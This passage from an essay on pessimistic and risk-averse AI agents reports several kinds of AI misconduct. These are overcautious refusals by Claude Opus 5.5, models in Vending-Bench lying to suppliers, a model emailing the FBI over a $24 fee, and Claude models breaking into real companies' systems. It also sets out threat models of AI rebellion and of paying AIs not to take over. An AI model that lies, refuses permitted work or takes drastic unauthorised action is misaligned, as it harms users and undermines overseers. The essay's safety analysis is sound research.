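With these beliefs, the lockout never scores highest, whatever share the designers choose. But if an alarm raises the saboteur's probability from 4% to 10% and lowers the ordinary day's by the same amount, the average over the worst 10% is 0.30 for locking out, 0.16 for standing by and 0.09 for operating. Tail averages prevent a very unlikely world from determining the choice by itself, but they rely on the probabilities of rare events, which are the hardest to estimate.

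Researchers have used tail averages to train language models. In *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), a model trained this way earned a higher average reward than the alternatives on the least favourable prompts. Such training normally fixes the degree of caution in advance. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a single model whose users can choose the degree of risk aversion each time they run it. That makes a bad setting easier to correct, though someone still has to notice it. The tail in this research consists of outputs that the training process can sample and score, so it doesn't cover a danger that never comes up in training.

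### Averaging over hypotheses first

An infra-Bayesian agent averages across hypotheses and takes the minimum only within each one, so an unlikely threat can't outweigh everything else unless guarding against it requires giving up little. Aryal and colleagues built an agent that tests how this works in practice. As a check, they first gave it nothing to take a minimum over, and it behaved exactly like a standard Bayesian learner on four gambling machines.

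They then used a machine whose payout chances could change at every step in a way the agent couldn't predict. The first arm's chance of paying out was always between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, because that arm's worst case is better. At worst, the agent loses 0.3 per pull compared with the better arm, while an agent that always pulled the first arm could lose 0.5.

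This is a modest success, since Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm. The agents that did worse had priors concentrated on a single extreme case. The infra-Bayesian agent would ignore the first arm even if it kept giving higher rewards. That makes sense if an adversary is setting a trap, but otherwise the agent gives up reward for no benefit.

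Another task was a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave a second, open box alone. The agent chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy, taking only the closed box when the predictor was right more than 55% of the time. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the task tested how it plans when the world responds to its policy, not how it copes with unknown dangers.

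The third task was the gambling machine with the catastrophic arm, described earlier. In a risky world, each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to the expected regret, so the regret figures can be converted into numbers of pulls, out of 100 per run. The median regret was equivalent to one pull for the infra-Bayesian agent and about 64 for the standard agent with the wrong prior. At the 95th percentile, the figures were 15 pulls and all 100. Switching that standard agent to Thompson sampling, which explores more, only reduced its median to 62 pulls.

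In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent keeps acting as if there might be a trap, so its regret grows linearly with time. Aryal and colleagues list this among the limitations of their results.

A different weakness of the theory's general guarantees is that they allow an agent to behave senselessly when things go better than the worst case. For each law, or partial hypothesis, that the agent considers, they ensure only that its average loss approaches the lowest it could achieve if everything the law left open went as badly as possible. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concludes that the guarantees proved so far are "pretty weak", although the theory might plausibly lead to better ones.

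Suppose each bad observation loses the agent 10 and a foolish action loses it 1 more. A policy acts sensibly unless good and bad observations alternate perfectly, in which case it takes the foolish action every time. If a law allows any sequence of observations, the worst one is all bad, with a loss of 10 per step. The agent loses only 6 per step on the alternating sequence, including the loss from the foolish action, so that sequence doesn't affect the worst case. If the law instead keeps the chance of a bad observation below 100%, a long alternating sequence is too unlikely to matter. The policy therefore satisfies the guarantee, but it takes the foolish action forever if the observations really do alternate.

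The post illustrates this with a story about an agent that knows a hot stove will burn its hand and expects everything else to go badly too. One day the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. None of its laws allows for this much good luck, so it has no plan for the situation and might as well touch the stove. The author calls the story somewhat unfair, because a law that explained most of the good luck would remove the problem.

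One remedy is to add a law that limits the average loss from events the agent doesn't understand, but it is hard to choose the period for the average. If the period is fixed, a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually violate the law. If the period is the agent's whole life, the agent can't test the law in time. For example, it might have to spend half its life touching stoves to find out whether they later turn things to gold. Testing a pessimistic agent only on disasters would miss this kind of fault, because it appears when things go unexpectedly well.

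### Being pessimistic only about chosen questions

*Safety cases for Pessimism* suggests making an agent pessimistic about a few questions and risk-neutral about everything else. Its main example is lying. Designers can easily provide training data in which every lie earned the lowest reward, but at least two world-models fit such data: one in which every lie is punished, and one in which only the lies that people can recognise are punished. An agent that trusted the second model might learn to lie more skilfully.

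The adversary selects the model that punishes every lie, as long as that model is within its loss budget. The agent then assigns the lowest value even to a lie that nobody could detect. The agent also trains inside the adversary's model, where it can try new kinds of lie and be punished for them before it can tell them to anyone.

Designers could limit the pessimism to lying by using examples of truths and lies to train several models that estimate the probability that the agent is lying. Suppose three plausible models give a statement probabilities of 2%, 5% and 60%. If a true statement is worth 0.9, a lie 0 and silence 0.5, the agent should speak only if the probability is below 44%. An agent that used the average, 22%, would speak, but a pessimistic agent uses the 60% and stays silent. It can still use ordinary probabilities for decisions that don't involve lying, such as whether to take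 a ferry.

The pump controller's designers could choose the question "Will this lockout be punished?" The lockout is then worth 0 in every world, and the agent averages over everything else. It operates the pumps, which has an expected value of 0.857. Even if it became certain of a saboteur, it would stand by rather than lock anyone out. If the designers instead chose "Is there a saboteur?", the agent would treat the saboteur as certain and lock everyone out immediately.

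What an agent is pessimistic about matters more than how pessimistic it is, because pessimism about its own unusual acts restrains it, while pessimism about outside threats pushes it towards drastic precautions. Choosing what the agent is pessimistic about therefore seems the most promising of these methods, but unlike Cohen and Hutter's theorem, it requires somebody to define the bad event. For example, an agent that is pessimistic about lockouts may still burn the fuel. The method also fails if every plausible model leaves out the same kind of lie.

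### Risk aversion in resources

Pessimism about worlds differs from risk aversion, though the two are easily confused. A pessimistic agent distrusts its probabilities, while a risk-averse agent may trust them completely but values each extra dollar less than the one before. The table compares a pessimistic agent that values every dollar equally with a risk-averse agent that considers all possible biases equally likely.

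| Choice | Pessimistic agent | Risk-averse agent |
|---|---|---|
| $40, or $100 if a fair coin lands heads | Bets (worst case worth $50) | Takes the $40 (bet worth $38) |
| $35, or $100 if a coin with a 30–70% chance of heads lands heads | Takes the $35 (worst case worth $30) | Bets (bet worth $38) |

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends that AI companies consider training their systems to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power. If an AI turned out to have goals its developers didn't intend, they could then pay it to cooperate. The example AI has the utility function

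u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is its wealth in dollars. The utility can't exceed 1, so owning the universe is worth only slightly more to this AI than owning a few hundred dollars.

Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of giving it almost unlimited wealth and otherwise leaves it with nothing. It also thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars for cooperating. It cooperates if

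0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which requires x to be more than 100 × ln 51, or about $393.20. An offer of $394 is therefore enough. Spread over time, it amounts to about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year. If the AI were 90% sure of being paid, about $81 would do.

More risk aversion wouldn't necessarily make the AI safer. Forethought warns that an overly risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. The example AI, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01, would cooperate, but one with a coefficient above about 0.072 would steal. Much less risk aversion could still work. An AI with a coefficient 10,000 times smaller than the example AI's would need an offer of about $3.94 million to cooperate, which Forethought thinks could be worth paying for very capable systems.

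No payment works if the AI thinks its rebellion is at least as likely to succeed as people are to pay. Forethought accepts that this could be true of extremely powerful AIs. It hopes to make deals with weaker ones first, paying them to reveal any unintended goals and to help make later systems safe.

### Objections to paying for cooperation

The example utility function has a ceiling but no floor, the same combination that was dangerous in the fuel store. This AI would pay up to about $90 to remove a 1% chance of losing $500, although the expected loss is only $5. It might therefore take over to prevent a catastrophe, much as the pump controller locked people out to stop a saboteur.

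Forethought replies that such an AI cares almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing it. In its example, the AI wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that creates 2,000 red ones. A rebellion with a 50% chance of success would reduce the risk to 10%. If the AI cooperates, the risk remains 20%, but in 51% of the cases where the catastrophe happens, the AI will have been paid and will have made 394 blue paperclips. The AI cooperates because this leaves a 9.8% chance of a catastrophe with nothing to soften it, compared with 10% if it rebels.

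This works only if the AI can collect and spend its payment even when the catastrophe happens. Thornley considers a harder case, in which giving honest advice leads to catastrophe with 99% probability, and rebelling leads with 50% probability to a catastrophe that nothing softens. The AI then needs at least a 49.5% chance of "banking" some progress towards its goal. Thornley finds this plausible because an AI with almost any goal can bank some progress. A paperclip-maker, for example, can make some paperclips now. It is less clear what an AI could bank if its only goal was to prevent a certain disaster.

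Forethought concedes that a risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might refuse any instruction that slightly raised the risk of a terrible future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse. Payment would reduce the problem. An AI more than 90% sure of receiving and spending its payment in a catastrophe would accept instructions that multiplied the risk by about 10. It would have to be more than 99.9% sure to accept a factor of 1,000. Forethought therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare without other constraints.

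Critics also worry that cautious AIs would wait. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether the proposal would remove "warning shots", leaving only AIs that rebel when nobody can stop them. In the LessWrong discussion *risk averse ais*, a commenter named Ryan argued that a failed takeover would persuade people far more than evidence from a deal. The reply was that relying on failed takeovers as evidence means accepting some chance that an attempt succeeds. Deals could also produce evidence that anyone with access to the AI could check by giving it money, telling it to donate the money to charity and seeing whether it does. Ryan still expected this evidence to be weaker, but would probably choose risk-averse AIs over risk-neutral ones.

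Ryan's other concern was that an AI with hidden goals might become too cautious to accept any deal, which is the harmful inaction problem again. The suggested answer was a promise of $1,000 with few conditions, but that helps only if the AI considers accepting safer than staying quiet. Ryan also expected that companies would not want to deploy a model that had taken a deal. They might keep retraining until the model stopped taking deals, which could select for worse motives.

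Rival bidders seem less of a problem. If the AI assigns a 51% chance to its developers paying $394 and at most a 50% chance to an outsider paying anything, the outsider can't win it over, however large the offer.

### Whether training can produce the right amount

The proposal depends on an AI learning from small bets in training how to behave when the stakes are enormous. Forethought reports that in early experiments on language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to astronomically high ones.

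In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried teaching risk aversion as a character trait. They wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse agent, with the same utility function as a target, and trained four models to act as if those descriptions were always in their instructions. They then varied the test format, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words like "likely". The best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46–57% for models trained on the original test format. For the two Gemma models, training on the original format worked at least as well as character training.

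The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to check whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. All four models also became more likely to prefer quick rewards. Developers who tried this training would therefore need to test for small thefts, such as an AI stealing $10, as carefully as they test for rebellion.

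## Looking for these failures in current AI models

Training a language model to be risk-averse doesn't turn it into a pessimistic agent. The model writes one token at a time, using patterns from human writing and from later training. Nothing in its design lists possible worlds or compares their minimum values, so it doesn't compute a maximin, though it can behave as if it did. If a model running the city's pumps locked the operators out, it might have reasoned that it had to guard against a saboteur. It might also have misread a sensor, followed an instruction to keep the pumps running no matter what, or imitated how thrillers usually continue such a crisis. Experiments can show that current models fail in ways that resemble a pessimistic agent's failures, but the resemblance doesn't confirm the theory.

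### A failing shop and the FBI

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put nine language models in charge of a simulated vending machine, five times each. The model started each run with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. It had to order stock by email, set prices and tell a second AI agent when to fill the machine.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most on average, but one of its runs collapsed after about 18 simulated days. The model treated the expected delivery date as proof that its stock had arrived, but the goods were due later that day, so the second agent couldn't find anything to put in the machine. The model looked for a support team that didn't exist, then declared the business closed. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it wrote an email to the FBI reporting a cyber crime. The supposed theft came to $24, and the model still had $476, enough to pay the fee for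 another 238 days. It could have solved the original problem by checking the stock again later.

Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake. It threatened a supplier over a $272.50 order that had in fact arrived, demanding $30,926.50 and shortening its deadlines from 30 days to one second.

In both runs, a model mistook a harmless event for an attack and reacted drastically. Worst-case planning doesn't explain this well, because closing the shop didn't protect the model from anything. Other models misjudged deliveries in the same way but became passive. After one such mistake, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages failing to use its tools, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up with about half its money left. Backlund and Petersson blame a loss of coherence over long tasks. A full memory doesn't seem to be the cause, since the day a model's memory filled up was only weakly correlated (0.17) with the day its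 sales stopped.

Newer models do much better on a harder version of the test. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, suppliers may try to cheat, deliveries can be late, and the simulation lasts a year. The best models keep working steadily throughout. They have better tools for notes and reminders than the 2025 models had, which may explain some of the improvement.

The newer models' misconduct looks different too. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, took about 21% off the prices it had really paid and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. The test's instructions tell the model that only its final bank balance counts. The models lied for profit, and fear of a threat had little to do with it.

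### When a precaution confirms the other side's fear

In the pump example, the saboteur's behaviour didn't depend on what the agent did. A rival that is also afraid will react to the agent's precautions, which can make the feared world more likely. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this problem between states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), where many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe.

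Suppose two states each choose whether to hold back or to arm. The first number in each cell is the value to state A, and the second is the value to state B. (The numbers are invented.)

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.7 |
| A arms | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Each state does best, with a payoff of 0.9, if both hold back. But holding back could yield as little as 0.1, while arming yields at least 0.4, so a state that follows maximin (choosing the option with the best worst case) arms. If both states do this, each gets 0.4, although neither wanted a conflict.

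A state that maximised expected value would hold back if it thought the other state was more than 60% likely to hold back. Suppose B is such a state. It thinks A is 80% likely to be peaceful, and it assumes that a peaceful state arms 10% of the time and a hostile state always arms. B therefore thinks A will hold back with probability 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, so B holds back.

A is peaceful, but it follows maximin and arms. B had put the chance that A was hostile at 20%, and it assumes that a hostile A would always arm and a peaceful A would arm 10% of the time. After seeing A arm, B raises the chance that A is hostile to 71%. It now expects only a 26% chance that A will hold back next time, so it arms as well. A sees this as proof that it was wise to arm.

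B wrongly assumed that a peaceful state rarely arms. If B had known that A would arm whatever its intentions, B would have learned nothing about those intentions from A's decision. B would still have had to prepare for an armed neighbour, but it wouldn't have concluded that A wanted war.

Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when defensive weapons look the same as offensive ones. If A could build something plainly useful only for defence, it could improve its own worst case without worsening B's.

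### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have used wargames to test whether language models fall into this kind of spiral. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models that are now old. In each run, one model played all eight nations for 14 simulated days, and each model played three scenarios ten times. Military capacity rose under all five models, even when the simulation began without a conflict.

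GPT-3.5 launched a few nuclear attacks, about 0.2% of its actions in the neutral scenario. In one case it attacked a nation that had just acquired nuclear weapons, saying it wanted to remove the threat. That sounds like a drastic precaution, but the model also gave regional dominance as a reason. Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to escalate from academic writing on international relations, which is more about how conflicts grow than how they subside.

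*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

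The security dilemma appears by name in some of the models' written reasoning. In one game, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for plans to strike first, and it de-escalated. In another, it recognised a dangerous spiral and escalated massively anyway, because backing down would show rivals that pressure worked. Knowing about the dilemma therefore didn't reliably stop the model from escalating.

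GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. During one crisis, it wrote that the time pressure and the threat to its survival might bias it "toward worst-case interpretations".

Worst-case planning doesn't explain the deadline effect well, though. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing 0.1 and nuclear war 0, and a last-minute strike leads to either victory or nuclear war. A maximin agent would accept defeat, because 0.1 is better than 0. An agent that maximised expected value would strike if the chance of victory was above 10%. A losing side that attacks just before the deadline looks more like a gambler than a pessimist, unless it considers defeat as bad as nuclear war.

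The design of the games may also explain some of the escalation. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of the rest of the scenario. In some prompts, Payne told the model that its opportunity might not come again, and one of the leaders had a risk-taking personality. The simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident, which caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Payne also points out that the models' training texts include many Cold War writings that treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable.

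A more direct test for pessimism is to compare a model's behaviour when its task is to gain something with its behaviour when its task is to avoid a loss. *Nuclear Deployed!* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with 12 older models. In its war scenarios, the model's task was either to make its country dominant or to resist an invasion. All but one of the models that used the catastrophic weapon did so more often when resisting an invasion. Avoidance of the worst case could explain the difference, but Xu and colleagues suspect that the weapon was easier to justify in defence. The simulation also made it hard to succeed without the weapon, since each action had a 75% chance of making matters worse. In similar scenarios set in a biology laboratory, the goal made no significant difference.

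In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested whether merely mentioning a threat changes a model's advice. They gave eight models 151 situations written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In some versions of the 76 crisis scenarios, they added a sentence saying that the country's survival was at stake and another raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. The table shows how much these sentences increased the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

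| Model | Increase in nuclear answers |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.3 percentage points |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 percentage points |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.1 percentage points |
| The other five | No significant change |

Jensen and colleagues always added the two sentences together, so the models may have responded to the danger or just to the suggestion of a strike.

Actual nuclear use made up less than 2% of each model's answers to the crisis questions. Payne's higher figures are for whole games, whereas Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A model with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would have about a 28% chance of using one at some point in a 16-turn game. GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies, used one in 64% of its games in Payne's study. Repetition therefore explains part of the gap, and the contest with a rival probably explains much of the rest.

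### Needless refusals and a preference for inaction

Researchers measure needless refusal by asking models harmless questions that sound dangerous. *XSTest* (2023), a well-known early test by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, contains 250 safe requests, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). It also includes 200 unsafe requests, so that a model can't do well by agreeing to everything.

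In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models choices between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble, and found many refusals they weren't looking for. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to choose every time the gamble was for itself, even though the tokens it could win had no use, and 69% of the time when the gamble was for a human. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, didn't refuse any of 17,750 requests.

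In a question about how much autonomy an AI system should have, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. The choice was the same in both cases, so caution about the outcome can't be the main reason for these refusals. A safety filter that reacts to certain wordings may be responsible. The filter's refusals came without explanations, so Mikaelson and colleagues couldn't investigate further.

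The models that did answer were mostly close to risk-neutral. In the basic version, a model chose between a sure amount and a gamble that paid 20 tokens or nothing, and the researchers looked for the sure amount at which it stopped gambling. A risk-neutral model switches at about 9.5 on their scale. GPT-5.6 Sol switched there whether the tokens were for itself, another AI or a human. Opus 5 switched at 9.1 for itself and 8.0 for a human. It was also strongly risk-averse in six of 13 more realistic situations, while the other models rarely were.

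Opus 5 sometimes had good reason to be cautious. In the autonomy question, it accepted a guarantee of making 14 in every 100 decisions without human review instead of a gamble that averaged 45. It argued that oversight catches errors it might not notice itself. A designer who wants an AI system to be pessimistic about its own unsupervised acts should welcome that answer. The same attitude could lead to much worse results if the model were choosing crops or bus routes.

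Caution also increased with the stakes. Opus 5 would give up about 5% of a gamble's expected value to avoid the risk when the gamble was worth $10 on average, and about 15% when it was worth $10 million. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share rose from zero to about 8%. A company that tests a model with small sums may therefore find it more cautious than expected when the sums are large.

None of this shows whether the models are pessimistic, since a pessimistic agent that knows a coin is fair can bet on it just as a risk-neutral one would. To detect pessimism, the researchers would have to hide the odds or include a small chance of catastrophe. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their 50:50 gambles leave out rare disasters.

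Evidence from moral dilemmas points more clearly towards inaction. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with representative samples of Americans. In dilemmas where breaking a moral rule would produce a better overall result, the models usually favoured doing nothing, a tendency called omission bias, and did so more strongly than people did.

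Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no". A model with that bias looks passive when asked "Should I act?" and active when asked "Should I leave things as they are?" Cheung and colleagues varied the wording to separate this bias from a bias towards inaction, and found both. They then compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably causes the biases. So the models may have learned which answers people find acceptable in a chatbot, without comparing the worst cases of the possible actions.

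### Too little suspicion

Models can also be too slow to suspect that something is wrong. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that GPT-5.1 ran a vending machine badly because it trusted its suppliers too much. It paid one supplier before receiving the details of its order, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. In one of Payne's games, Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real attack, but it still predicted that no attack would come and lost the game on that turn.

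The most serious examples involved real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real companies or organisations during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. The instructions partly explain the break-ins, since a model that never believed its operators would be of little use. But Anthropic also found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

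Pessimism about one chosen question, whether the system is real, would have helped here. A model that assumes the worst on that question will stop and ask unless it has ruled out that the system is real. That would slow down many legitimate security tests, but the people running them can usually answer a question.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published principles that deal with drastic action and unnecessary caution. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution lists a few things Claude must never do, such as helping to create biological weapons. These rules limit Claude's own actions but don't require it to use any means available to stop other people from doing the same things. This matters for the saboteur problem because an agent whose goal was to prevent a disaster could use that goal to justify a lockout, but an agent with a rule against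 taking control couldn't.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) reaches a similar result by restricting the model's goals. Models aren't supposed to pursue self-preservation or gather resources as ends in themselves, or act as law enforcers. The email to the FBI would be hard to reconcile with either document, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out before both versions.

Anthropic is more explicit about the downsides of refusing. It writes in its constitution that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. It recognises that stopping to wait for a human can waste a lot of time on a long task, and suggests that Claude look for ways to keep working, such as making reversible choices. It asks Claude to be especially careful just before a destructive action. OpenAI includes helpfulness and freedom for users among its main principles, and asks models to limit side effects that would be hard to undo.

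In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to be careful about concluding that a situation isn't real. The security incidents happened months after Anthropic published that advice, so a written principle isn't evidence of how a model will behave. Both documents largely leave the model to judge what to do when a human doesn't answer, waiting does harm, and every available action is hard to reverse.

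### A test that varies the evidence

In most of these experiments, the researchers can't tell whether a model reacted too strongly, because they don't know how strongly it should have reacted. A better test would control how much evidence the model has for a threat and record whether it acts, waits or escalates.

The pump controller could serve as the setting. A language model runs simulated pumps and can act, by operating them normally or requiring two people to confirm each command; wait, by standing by and calling an operator; or escalate, by locking everyone out. Normal operation, the two-person rule and the lockout have the same values as in the earlier check for drastic precautions.

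Suppose the probability of sabotage is 4% before any alarm, and an alarm is nine times as likely if there is a saboteur as if there isn't. One alarm raises the probability to 27%. A second alarm from an independent sensor raises it to 77%, but a second alarm from the same faulty sensor leaves it at 27%. The table shows what different kinds of agent would do.

| Evidence | Chance of sabotage | Weighs the evidence | Plans for the worst | Counts alarms | Freezes |
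|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 4% | Operates | Locks out | Operates | Operates |
| One alarm | 27% | Two-person rule | Locks out | Two-person rule | Stands by |
| Two alarms, same sensor | 27% | Two-person rule | Locks out | Locks out | Stands by |
| Two alarms, separate sensors | 77% | Locks out | Locks out | Locks out | Stands by |

A model that operates normally in every row is ignoring the alarms. The third row is the most informative because it distinguishes models that weigh evidence from models that react more strongly each time the same information is repeated.

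The lockout in the last row is correct only because these values leave out the harm of losing human control. A second version of the test should include the earlier deduction of 0.25 in its instructions. The two-person rule is then better than a lockout no matter how likely sabotage is, so any lockout is a mistake.

Tests should also vary the weather. A model that waits as often in a storm as in dry weather is ignoring the harm that waiting can cause.

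Some further variations would help to find the cause of a failure:

- Half the runs should state the probability of sabotage, and half should give only the alarm records. A model that fails only with the records has trouble reading evidence, as the vending machine models did. A model that fails with both has trouble deciding.
- The instructions should mention the lockout as an option in only half the runs, whether or not there is an alarm. This separates the effect of a threat from the effect of a suggestion, which Jensen and colleagues couldn't do.
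- The order of the options should change at random, and yes-or-no questions should appear in both forms.

The model also needs to be able to propose an answer that the test doesn't list. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, models chose it in 19% of the answers about escalation, often to combine options or attach conditions.

Each condition needs many runs because answers to the same question can vary. In the nuclear study, all five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43% of the time. A tester needs about 140 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in lockouts from 5% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level. Combining four levels of evidence, two kinds of weather, two ways of giving the probability and two ways of presenting the lockout makes 32 conditions, or about 4,500 runs per model. Even 300 runs without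 a lockout would be consistent with a true rate of 1%.

The simulation should continue after the model makes its choice. An hour later, an engineer could report that the alarm was false, and the tester could record whether the model restores the operators' access.
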